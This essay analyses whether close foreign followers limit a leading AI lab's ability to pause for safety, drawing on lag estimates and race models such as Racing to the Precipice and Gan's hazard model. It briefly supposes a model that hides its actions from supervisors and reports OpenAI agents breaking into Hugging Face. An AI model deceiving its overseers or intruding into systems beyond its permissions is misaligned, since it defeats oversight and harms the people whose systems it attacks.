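# Do capable national followers leave a leading AI developer less room to pause for safety?

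## What a lead is and how it could buy time for safety

A few companies train the most capable AI systems. The strongest are American (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu release models that match the American ones some months later. Many researchers, and some of the companies' executives, think that making these systems safe may at some point require pausing or slowing development. Whether a company has room to do that depends partly on which competitors are behind it.

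Suppose an American company is seven months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival. In testing, its engineers discover that their newest model hides what it is doing from its supervisors, and they think a proper fix will take a year. If the company pauses for that year and the rival advances as fast as the company did, the rival catches up after seven months and leads for the other five, possibly with the same flaw and no fix. If the company doesn't pause, it builds its next model without having fixed the flaw. If the rival were three years behind, the company could take the year and still be ahead. Some people conclude that capable followers abroad make everyone race. Others reply that a lone leader is dangerous too, since nobody can check it if it is careless.

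### Lead, gap and catch-up time

The leader is the developer or country with the most capable AI system, and a follower is any developer or country behind the leader. A credible national follower is a country whose developers are close enough that the leader takes seriously the possibility that they will catch up.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an AI pause, distinguishes several quantities that the word "lead" can refer to. The capability gap is the difference in capability between leader and follower at one moment. The raw lead (Gan's "calendar lag") is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. Catch-up time is how many months the leader could completely halt development before the follower caught up.

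The story above treated raw lead and catch-up time as the same thing, but they are equal only if the follower moves exactly as fast as the leader did. It may well move more slowly. Part of a follower's progress comes from drafting, which means training on the leader's outputs, reading its published ideas, buying similar data later for less, or obtaining leaked secrets. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares the Chinese companies to a water-skier, who can sometimes go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If the leader halts, the follower has nothing new to draft behind. In Gan's example, a raw lead of six months yields a catch-up time of twelve, though Gan took both numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to them. If a similar ratio held, the company in the story would have its year.

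How fast a lead shrinks also depends on whether the leader pauses or only slows down. In a pause, the leader stops capability research or training while safety work continues, so the lead shrinks by whatever the follower gains. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) defines pacing as deliberately running frontier research and development below its maximum speed, for example under a cap on research computing, while continuing to deploy AI. Gan counts a pause as an extreme form of pacing, but it is clearer to keep the terms separate. A leader that paces its work loses ground only to the extent that the follower is now faster, and its lead grows if it is still the faster of the two.

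In a release delay, the company holds back a finished model for testing while development continues. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count this as pacing, because capabilities inside the company keep growing. The company gives up revenue, but its true lead may widen because the follower has fewer new models to learn from.

Much safety work requires none of the three. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that the safety laws then under discussion would add 1–2% to the cost of a training run, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. Followers become a problem for safety work that takes calendar time, like the year-long fix in the story.

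### The margin argument

The margin argument holds that a lead buys time for safety, so closer followers mean less safety. It needs four premises:

1. The leader has a margin.
2. It is willing to spend it.
3. The time it spends reduces risk.
4. The follower would be no safer if it arrived first.

Whether the margin exists at all is disputed. Parrack argues that a few months of research lead matter less than the American lead in computing power, which is worth years. Parrack also warns that a lead is hardly real if a rival can steal a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) or copy its algorithms overnight. American companies, in Parrack's view, are not on course to stop a determined state from doing so.

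Having a lead does not necessarily make a developer or government willing to slow down. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counted. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* repeats his remark as the standard case against slowing down. Others think a lead of similar size leaves some room to slow down. When Anthropic's chief, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to "pace the frontier", Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed slowing down only as far as possible without losing the lead over China, according to the Indian newspaper Mint. Trump called the idea a "sick conspiracy".

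The claim that time reduces risk is the one Gan's model spells out. Its central quantity is the hazard, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) · Ḟ] · e^(−S)

F is the leader's capability and Ḟ is its rate of increase. h(F) is the danger of having a system of that capability in use, and k(F) · Ḟ is the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. During a pause Ḟ is zero, so the danger from training disappears, but the danger from the existing system continues for as long as it stays in use. Delay therefore reduces the overall danger only if S grows fast enough. In Gan's example, a year of ordinary safety research multiplies the hazard by about 0.36. That figure comes from fitting the model to a scenario in which a year's delay cuts the probability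 of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, so it is not independent evidence that pauses work. A company that pauses for a year and learns little uses up its lead for a much smaller benefit.

The last consideration is how the follower itself would behave. In a May 2026 essay setting out two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that if China caught up or took the lead, authoritarian governments would shape the rules for AI and the best models would enable automated repression. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, and its argument is about what a government would do with a system that obeys it. The evidence is weaker that a Chinese developer would be more likely to lose control of its system. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* argues that open-weight models lag the frontier on safety, and ChinaTalk cites signs that Chinese companies rush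 their models out. If the follower were more careful than the leader, being overtaken would hurt the leader and its country but could leave the world safer.

### The counterweight argument

The counterweight argument is about a different danger, that a leader deploys something reckless. According to this argument, having several capable developers makes that harder, provided that the others can see the recklessness, can impose consequences for it, and are cautious themselves, and that being first does not give the leader a decisive advantage.

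A lead is hard for rivals to see. Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu, says in eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that American companies have many models they have not released. A rival that can study only released models knows little about what another company is training or running internally.

At least one case suggests that others can respond to an accident. The Next Web reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, and that Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2, a capable model from outside the leading companies, to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals can. Neither point quite addresses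 the premise, because limiting the damage from an accident is different from giving a developer a reason to be careful beforehand.

If followers are hasty, having more of them adds places where an accident can start. The margin argument depends on a follower being no safer than the leader, while the counterweight argument depends on rivals being careful enough to object to recklessness. Both can hold if all developers are about equally careful. But evidence that followers cut corners strengthens the case for a long lead and weakens the case for many developers.

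The last premise concerns whether anyone can win the AI race for good. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* distinguishes definite races, such as a marathon, which end with a winner, from indefinite ones, and puts AI among the indefinite. If AI has no finish line, a developer that reaches a capability first by cutting corners gains an advantage that others can still contest. The article nonetheless concludes that even short-lived differences in capability can have lasting consequences and that the United States must stay ahead. And if AI systems begin to build their own successors, a lead of a few months might compound into a permanent one.

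### How analysts measure a lag

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standardised tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and finds the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, give or take a point. The lag is the time between the two dates.

Scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 show how a lead can be measured in both time and capability. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that mark on 18 November 2025, with 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. By April, OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.7, so the capability gap was about six points, or less than 4% of the American score. Reports of near-parity and reports of a half-year lag can both be accurate, because a percentage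 gap in test scores does not measure time. Caixin Global (2026) put the gap between top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, citing Stanford University's AI Index, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%.

Even when a lead is measured in months, its size depends on the definition. Companies release models in steps, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. An analyst can count from the model just below, from the model just above, or from a smooth line through all the leader's models, which scaling01 prefers in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. For open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 when it counted an open model as caught up if it was plausibly as good as the older frontier model. The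 lag was six months when the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher. The average gap over the same period was eight points, or about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier recently.

A follower can also have a short lag in time but a large gap in scores if the leader has just made a jump. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a rival index from the firm Artificial Analysis, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was already at 60.

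All these methods date a model by its public release, which makes followers look closer than they are. Leading American companies sometimes keep their best models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's author personally estimates that accounting for this would add two months to Epoch's average of seven. If a company deliberately delayed a release, the measured lag would shrink further, even though the company's internal lead had not changed. Epoch mentions another bias in the same direction. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones.

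### The latest published lags

Because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the leading American ones closed, analysts often use the gap between open and closed models to estimate the gap between Chinese and American ones, or vice versa. The newest figures include hacking tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), several results collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and a forecast in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

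| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general capability | 7 on average (range 4–14) |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general capability | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4–7 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, reported by Mint | Open-weight and top American closed models | 4.4 |
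| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, visual and spatial reasoning | about 7 |
| October 2026 | Hindustan Times | Chinese and American models, researchers' estimates | 3–6 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6–7 |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models, forecast | up to 9 |
| December 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | 6.5 |

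It is hard to see a trend in these estimates. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months in its earlier internal tests to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2, although its American counterpart, CAISI, still judged that model significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch's October estimate, for the newer GLM-5.3, is no narrower. The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware is based on the assumption that tighter rules on renting chips and new defences against distillation (training one model on another's outputs) will slow the Chinese companies. The article also reports a wide gap on the Artificial Analysis index, with 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, shortly after a change in how the index works. A lag of six or seven months is a reasonable central estimate for late 2026, with perhaps two more months for unreleased models.

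### Rivals at home and rivals abroad

The seven-month lead in the opening story is the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one, but the American company in front keeps changing. On Epoch's scores, Google led in November 2025, OpenAI in December, Google again on 19 February 2026 and OpenAI again on 5 March. The margin was mostly about a point, which is roughly a month of progress at the frontier's usual rate. The error margins on these scores are several points wide, so the exact order is uncertain, but a company that paused alone would probably fall behind an American competitor within weeks, long before any Chinese developer caught up.

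Rivals in the same country answer to the same government, which can impose one rule on all of them. No government has that authority over both the leader and a rival abroad, so to pause, the leader needs either an agreement or a large enough lead to do without one. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) consider American companies slowing down together without a deal with China. They argue that the gap that matters is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down, since some of China's capability comes from American models, chips and data. In that case, the domestic rivals have stopped racing one another, and the foreign follower limits how long they can all wait.

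## "Racing to the Precipice" and later models of adding more developers

Several researchers have built small mathematical models of an AI race to study how safety changes when a rival gets closer or another developer joins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early one from Oxford University, and later models relax some of its assumptions.

### Capability minus safety

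In the 2013 model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. It then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects the danger, because the losers never finish an AI.

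A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

The version most relevant to a leader's margin is the one in which every team knows every other team's capability. Let Δ be the capability gap between the leader and the runner-up, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The runner-up can still win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, in which case its AI works with probability s − Δ and is worth 1 to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s. So it undercuts the leader whenever

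s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore takes the highest safety level that the runner-up will not undercut:

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race ends in disaster 60% of the time. The runner-up could win by cutting its safety to 0.2, which has an expected value of 0.2. Staying behind has the same expected value (0.4 × 0.5), so the runner-up has no reason to cut. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the runner-up could win at 0.4 and get 0.4 rather than 0.3. When the gap shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level halves to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80%. With a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader can take every precaution.

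The model expresses the margin argument mathematically, but it also assumes one of the argument's disputed premises, that the leader is willing to use its margin for safety. In the model, the leader has no other use for its margin, because extra safety doesn't reduce its payoff as long as it still wins. A real company could use its margin to earn more revenue or extend its lead.

### The nearest follower

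Adding a third team, 0.3 behind the leader, has no effect. That team would undercut the leader only if the leader's safety level were above 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the runner-up has already brought that level down to 0.4. If the runner-up dropped out, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.6.

For an American leader, the nearest rival is usually another American company. Taken literally, the model implies that the best Chinese developer doesn't affect how careful the leader is while the American companies race each other. The Chinese developer starts to matter once a merger or a national rule makes the American companies act as one team, because it is then the nearest follower. So "we can't slow down because of China" is a poor explanation of why a single company doesn't slow down today, but it could be a good objection to a rule slowing all American companies.

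The model gives every team the same enmity, but Armstrong and colleagues mention that one could vary it. Each rival's own Δ/e would then cap the leader's safety level, and the lowest cap would bind. If the third team had an enmity of 1, it would undercut any safety level above 0.3, constraining the leader more than the runner-up does despite being further behind. A foreign follower could be in this position if its government minds losing to the United States much more than American companies mind losing to each other.

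### More teams, more enmity, more information

The nearest-follower result assumes a fixed gap between the leader and the runner-up, but a new team can change that gap by landing between them or ahead of both. With n teams whose capabilities are all drawn from the same range, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as teams join. More teams therefore mean more danger on average, even though only the nearest follower matters to the leader in any particular race.

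Armstrong and colleagues also solve a version of the model in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In 2013 they thought this was close to the real situation, because AI researchers knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If a team in this position cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing raises its expected payoff by s × e. The cut also adds a risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), again with a maximum of 1.

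In another version, each team knows only its own capability x and chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to the same maximum. A strong team expects to win and so can be careful, while a weak team takes more risk.

The table gives the probability of disaster under their formulas when μ = 1, which means the range of capabilities is as wide as the advantage a team gets from dropping all precautions.

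| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| All capabilities | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Enmity never reduces the danger in any version. Extra teams usually increase it, but they make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

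Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as teams that know more. Once teams know their own capability, whether it is safer for them to know each other's as well depends on enmity, as the right-hand columns show. Teams that can see each other's capability have less reason to rush when the gap is large, but they cut precautions sharply when it is small.

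### Luck, and followers who cut corners

In the 2013 model the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part in a race between two states. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where m, the decisiveness of the race, measures how much a small lead counts. With m = 1, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time. With m = 50 it wins 99% of the time. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety level approaches the Δ/e of the 2013 model.

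Races are generally more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a lead in capability is more likely to win. In a less decisive race, luck will probably determine the winner, so a developer gains little by cutting corners. Decisiveness, written as m, also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, this knowledge makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that. A company that expects AI to speed up its own development, so that a few weeks' lead decides everything, in effect believes that m is high. If it is right, a small lead leaves it very little room to pause.

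The leader also acts on its estimate of the follower, which may be wrong. Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because the researchers chose them to show its mechanisms.

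One of their extensions drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Both states run risky tests, and each contributes equally to overall safety. With an enmity of 0.9 and no knowledge of capabilities, each state chooses only 55% of its former safety level, as long as neither was at the maximum. A state's precautions still reduce its chance of winning by the full amount, but they now provide only half of the overall safety. A reckless follower therefore adds danger of its own and gives the leader less reason to be careful.

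*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, looks more closely at what a follower does while it is behind. Two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period they can deploy it or wait. The most powerful version a state can build is also the one it understands least. Only a state that has fully mastered the technology can deploy it without any risk of disaster. When enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower waits, and the race becomes more dangerous only if the follower catches up. When enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it deploys early because that is its only chance of winning, so the danger falls if it catches up.

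This is a problem for the margin argument, because here the follower causes much of the danger, and does so because it is behind. A longer lead helps only if it is long enough to make the follower give up, or if the follower doesn't much mind losing.

Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they have when the chance of this causing a disaster is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the follower can hold back while it is behind, and above 20% the leader can too. A safety advance that reduced the chance from 18% to 16% could lead both states to deploy at full power. These are the least dangerous equilibria, and real rivals might do worse. The margin argument relies on time spent on safety reducing risk, but whether it does depends partly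 on what the rivals do with the result.

### The hurdle for one more month of delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) holds each developer's safety effort fixed and examines speed instead. It uses the same hazard formula as *Agreements Have a Clock* and covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power among capability research, safety research (5%) and serving customers. A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's business. If no catastrophe occurs, each keeps its business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize.

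A month of delay gives safety research more time, so it usually reduces the total hazard over the takeoff period. Gan calculates how large this reduction has to be before a developer accepts the delay. The hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of developers, and r is the discount rate, or how much less a payoff is worth if it arrives a month later. κ is how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake in the industry.

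In the example with three developers, r is 0.25% a month, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. With these numbers, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A developer that arrives a month earlier gains 0.25% from not having to wait. It gains another κ(N − 1)π/N, or 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 / 3 = 2.5%, from better odds of winning the prize, for a total of 2.75%. But it runs only one of the three frontier programmes, so by hurrying alone it adds only a third of the hazard that all three would add by hurrying together. It will therefore accept a month's delay only if a month's delay by all three would reduce the hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

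A racing developer requires an 8.3% safety gain to justify a month's delay. Of this, 7.5 percentage points come from the contest for the prize, 0.5 from each developer counting only its share of the hazard, and 0.25 from impatience. Under a common rule, all three developers would slow down together. One of them would still win the prize and none would gain or lose position, so the required gain would be only 0.25%, about 1/33 as much.

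Adding a developer to this model raises the hurdle, because each developer then has one more rival to win the prize from and is responsible for a smaller share of the hazard.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
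| Four or five, racing | 10.6% or more | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 0.25% | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

One developer acting alone reduces the risk of catastrophe far less than a common rule does. If one of the three cut its capability research to 0.06%, almost a complete halt, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule.

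Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model the hurdle stays at 8.3% and the race continues. Audits might still push companies to do more safety work. When Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. The developers use part of the extra safety to go faster, and put the remaining 75% of their computing power into capability research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be 4%. These results don't measure how well the accord's audits would work, and Gan doesn't claim they do.

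### When every developer brings its own hazard

The table rests on the assumption that, for any given research share, total hazard is the same however many developers there are, so each newcomer only divides it into smaller portions. This isolates the effect of competition on incentives. But a new developer that trains its own frontier systems is also a new source of hazard.

Gan therefore also tries a version in which every developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. A developer's own haste then adds the same danger whether it has one rival or four. Meanwhile, its chance of winning the prize shrinks with each newcomer, and the prize becomes a smaller part of what the whole industry stands to lose. The hurdle is 7.5% for two developers, peaks at 8.3% for three, and falls to about 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. So once there are three developers, a newcomer can make each of them go slower.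 Total risk still rises with each added developer, from one to five, because the extra source of danger outweighs the slower pace. Gan presents this as a numerical result that might not hold with other inputs.

This version fits followers abroad better, since a Chinese or European frontier programme brings its own risk of accidents. It also shows that more developers can make a catastrophe more likely without making everyone race harder, though people often treat the two claims as one.

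Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead hold the industry's total resources constant. Firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same resources over more firms shifts more of the total into speed and raises the probability of doom once artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk once AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

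They list both consolidation and "cautious public entry" among the policies that can help. In some circumstances, then, adding a careful public developer can improve matters, which a simple count of developers would not show.

### Publishing everything at once

In Gan's model, the developers would also slow down if they all published every capability finding immediately. They would share a single frontier, so nobody could get ahead and there would be no contest for the prize. Each developer's research would move everyone's frontier, so its effect on total hazard would be proportional to its effect on everyone's arrival. The hurdle would drop to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule.

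This result requires near-complete openness. A developer that publishes late has a head start until then, which brings back part of the race. Releasing the weights of a finished model, as the leading Chinese companies do, is far from open enough. Developers would also have to give up private research. Foreign rivals could read the findings while keeping their own work secret, and publication would then let them keep following closely behind the companies that published. Gan acknowledges this last problem but leaves it out of the model.

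### How far the assumptions carry the results

In Gan's model, the developers are identical and arrive at the same time. Because nobody has a lead, the model can't show how a leader's behaviour changes when a follower moves from twelve months behind to six. The 2013 model can show this, but its teams choose a safety level once and never learn or respond afterwards.

The size of the prize effect also rests on an assumption. Gan assumed that three racing developers would put half of their computing power into capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. The 8.3% hurdle follows from that choice. With κ at half its value, three developers use 8% of their computing power for research and the probability of catastrophe is 49%. With κ doubled, they use 95% and the probability is 81%. In both cases racing is much more dangerous than a common rule, so the direction of the result is more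 robust than its size. The 95% figure, which also appears for four or five developers, leaves no computing power for customers. This is possible only because the model leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff period, whereas a real company that stopped serving customers would soon have trouble paying for its chips.

The 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed again comes from the AI Futures Project. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the hurdle for three developers falls to 1.7% a month, and a common rule reduces the probability to about 4%. Racing is still worse, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the starting probability is below about 12%, no value of κ makes three racing developers choose the assumed pace. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that report medians of 5–10%, and reasonably argues that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than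 such general estimates. But someone who accepts the surveyed figures even for a fast takeoff can't use these results.

Leaving out foreign rivals matters most for the common rule. Its takeoff period of 69 months is 51 months longer than the racing one, and no recent estimate puts China nearly that far behind. The last row of the table is more realistic because it allows at most 12 months of delay. Gan doesn't derive that limit from a rival's progress, but a foreign follower that could catch up in about a year would impose a similar one. With the limit, the best common rule leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe, compared with 6% without it. On these numbers, the foreign follower would remove much of the benefit of domestic coordination, although a year's delay would still help a lot.

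The models are also of little use for judging the counterweight argument, because in nearly all of them rivals can only race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) is a partial exception. In its model, careless developers move faster and save the cost of precautions, but customers may find out and buy from the rival instead.

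Suppose a careful and a careless developer compete for sales worth 4 in each round. Precautions cost 1, and the careless developer, which skips them, is one and a half times as fast. If customers never find out about the missing precautions, the careless developer earns 2.4 a round and the careful one 0.6. If customers find out half the time and switch, the careful developer earns 1.8 and the careless one 1.2. A capable rival that customers can switch to makes recklessness less profitable, much as the counterweight argument claims.

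This works only while the final prize is far away. Cimpeanu and colleagues set the prize for finishing first at 10,000. If the race takes a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.015 a round to the careless developer, so the outcome depends mainly on sales. If it takes 100 rounds, the prize is worth 150 a round, before allowing for the risk of disaster, and lost sales hardly matter. In such a short race, when the probability of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, developers would be better off if all were careful but tend to end up careless.

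Cimpeanu and colleagues also simulated groups of a hundred or more developers. When a few developers competed with many others and most competed with only a few, unsafe development was much less common than when everyone had the same number of competitors. The researchers suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on the developers with the most competitors. That may be useful for AI companies in general, but the frontier has only a handful of developers, and a regulator can't reach a rival abroad.

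## DeepSeek R1 and the American refusal to slow down

On 20 January 2025 a little-known Chinese company, DeepSeek, released R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best at a fraction of the cost. The race models predict that American developers would become less careful as their lead shrank. They did hurry in 2025, but they were also competing with one another, which could also explain the hurry.

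### What R1 showed

DeepSeek built R1 in two stages. It first made V3, a general model trained on large amounts of text, which it released in December 2024. It then trained V3 further with reinforcement learning. The model wrote out its reasoning on problems with checkable answers, and the training strengthened whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model with o1-preview, four months before R1.

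About a week after R1's release, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was the real innovation and that R1 essentially replicated OpenAI's work. He wrote that developers had spent little on reinforcement learning because it was so new, and that raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so for a while any company with a good general model could catch up cheaply. He expected that to end once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

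Amodei also disputed the headline claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's comparable model, had cost a few tens of millions to train 9–12 months earlier. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the American models, so a training cost eight times lower would have been normal. He put V3's lag at 7–10 months. A Chinese company had been the first to deliver the expected drop in cost, which was new.

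Amodei competes with DeepSeek and had a reason to play it down, but his estimate agrees with Epoch AI's later average lag of seven months. R1 probably changed beliefs about the Chinese lag more than it changed the lag itself, and a leader acts on those beliefs. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% in reaction to R1.

### Releases, spending and testing after R1

A week after R1 came out, Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on X that a new competitor was invigorating and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, but R1 doesn't explain that date, because Altman had already said in mid-January, before R1, that o3-mini would arrive in a couple of weeks. R1 may have brought other releases forward. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, the biggest spending plan of the month, one day after R1's release, which was too soon for it to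 be a reaction. The plan was to put up to $500 billion into American data centres.

If Amodei's account of the economics is right, spending would have kept rising without DeepSeek. On his account, when a new technique lets a company build a $10 million model for $5 million, the company still spends $10 million or more to get a better model, because better models are worth so much. Amodei expected American developers to adopt DeepSeek's techniques and go on spending billions.

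DeepSeek most clearly strengthened the call for export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Amodei had argued for tighter controls a few weeks earlier, and after R1 he called them "even more existentially important". He expected that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought that if China obtained that many chips, both countries would have such systems, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it didn't, the United States might use its AI to build better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei responded to a closer follower by trying to widen the American lead, and he didn't call for American developers to slow down until September 2026.

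The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models for dangers from months to days. We would expect this from the margin argument, but the newspaper named Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the competitors behind the rush. OpenAI's nearest followers were American, so the report fits the 2013 race model, in which the nearest follower limits how cautious the leader can be.

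The political tone changed too. At the Paris AI summit, three weeks after R1's release, Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Anthropic wanted to hold China back, but it also wanted more rules at home. In its statement on the summit, it urged governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help outside evaluators measure the risks.

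### Beijing's pressure on its own companies

A year before R1, Chinese AI companies were under pressure to be cautious. *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, describes how China's leaders were at first wary of ChatGPT. They restricted deepfakes, then censored the inputs and outputs of generative models. At one point, each company had to prepare as many as 70,000 questions to test whether its model gave safe answers.

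Many Chinese companies were so far behind that they relied on Llama, which Meta gives away. In late 2023, the Biden administration tightened its chip controls. In spring 2024, ten government agencies called one leading Chinese developer in a single month, urging it to act on home-grown models. Regulators let companies with good records skip reviews of their training data and made it easier to use computing power abroad. Local governments offered researchers cheap computing time.

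In this case a government loosened its rules because its companies were behind, which is better evidence of racing than most of the American reaction to R1. The case also resembles the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a fairly capable follower that badly wants to win takes more risks while it is behind. But many of the Chinese rules were about censorship, so relaxing them may have had little effect on precautions against accidents. State support also did little to produce R1, since DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, largely funded the company through his hedge fund.

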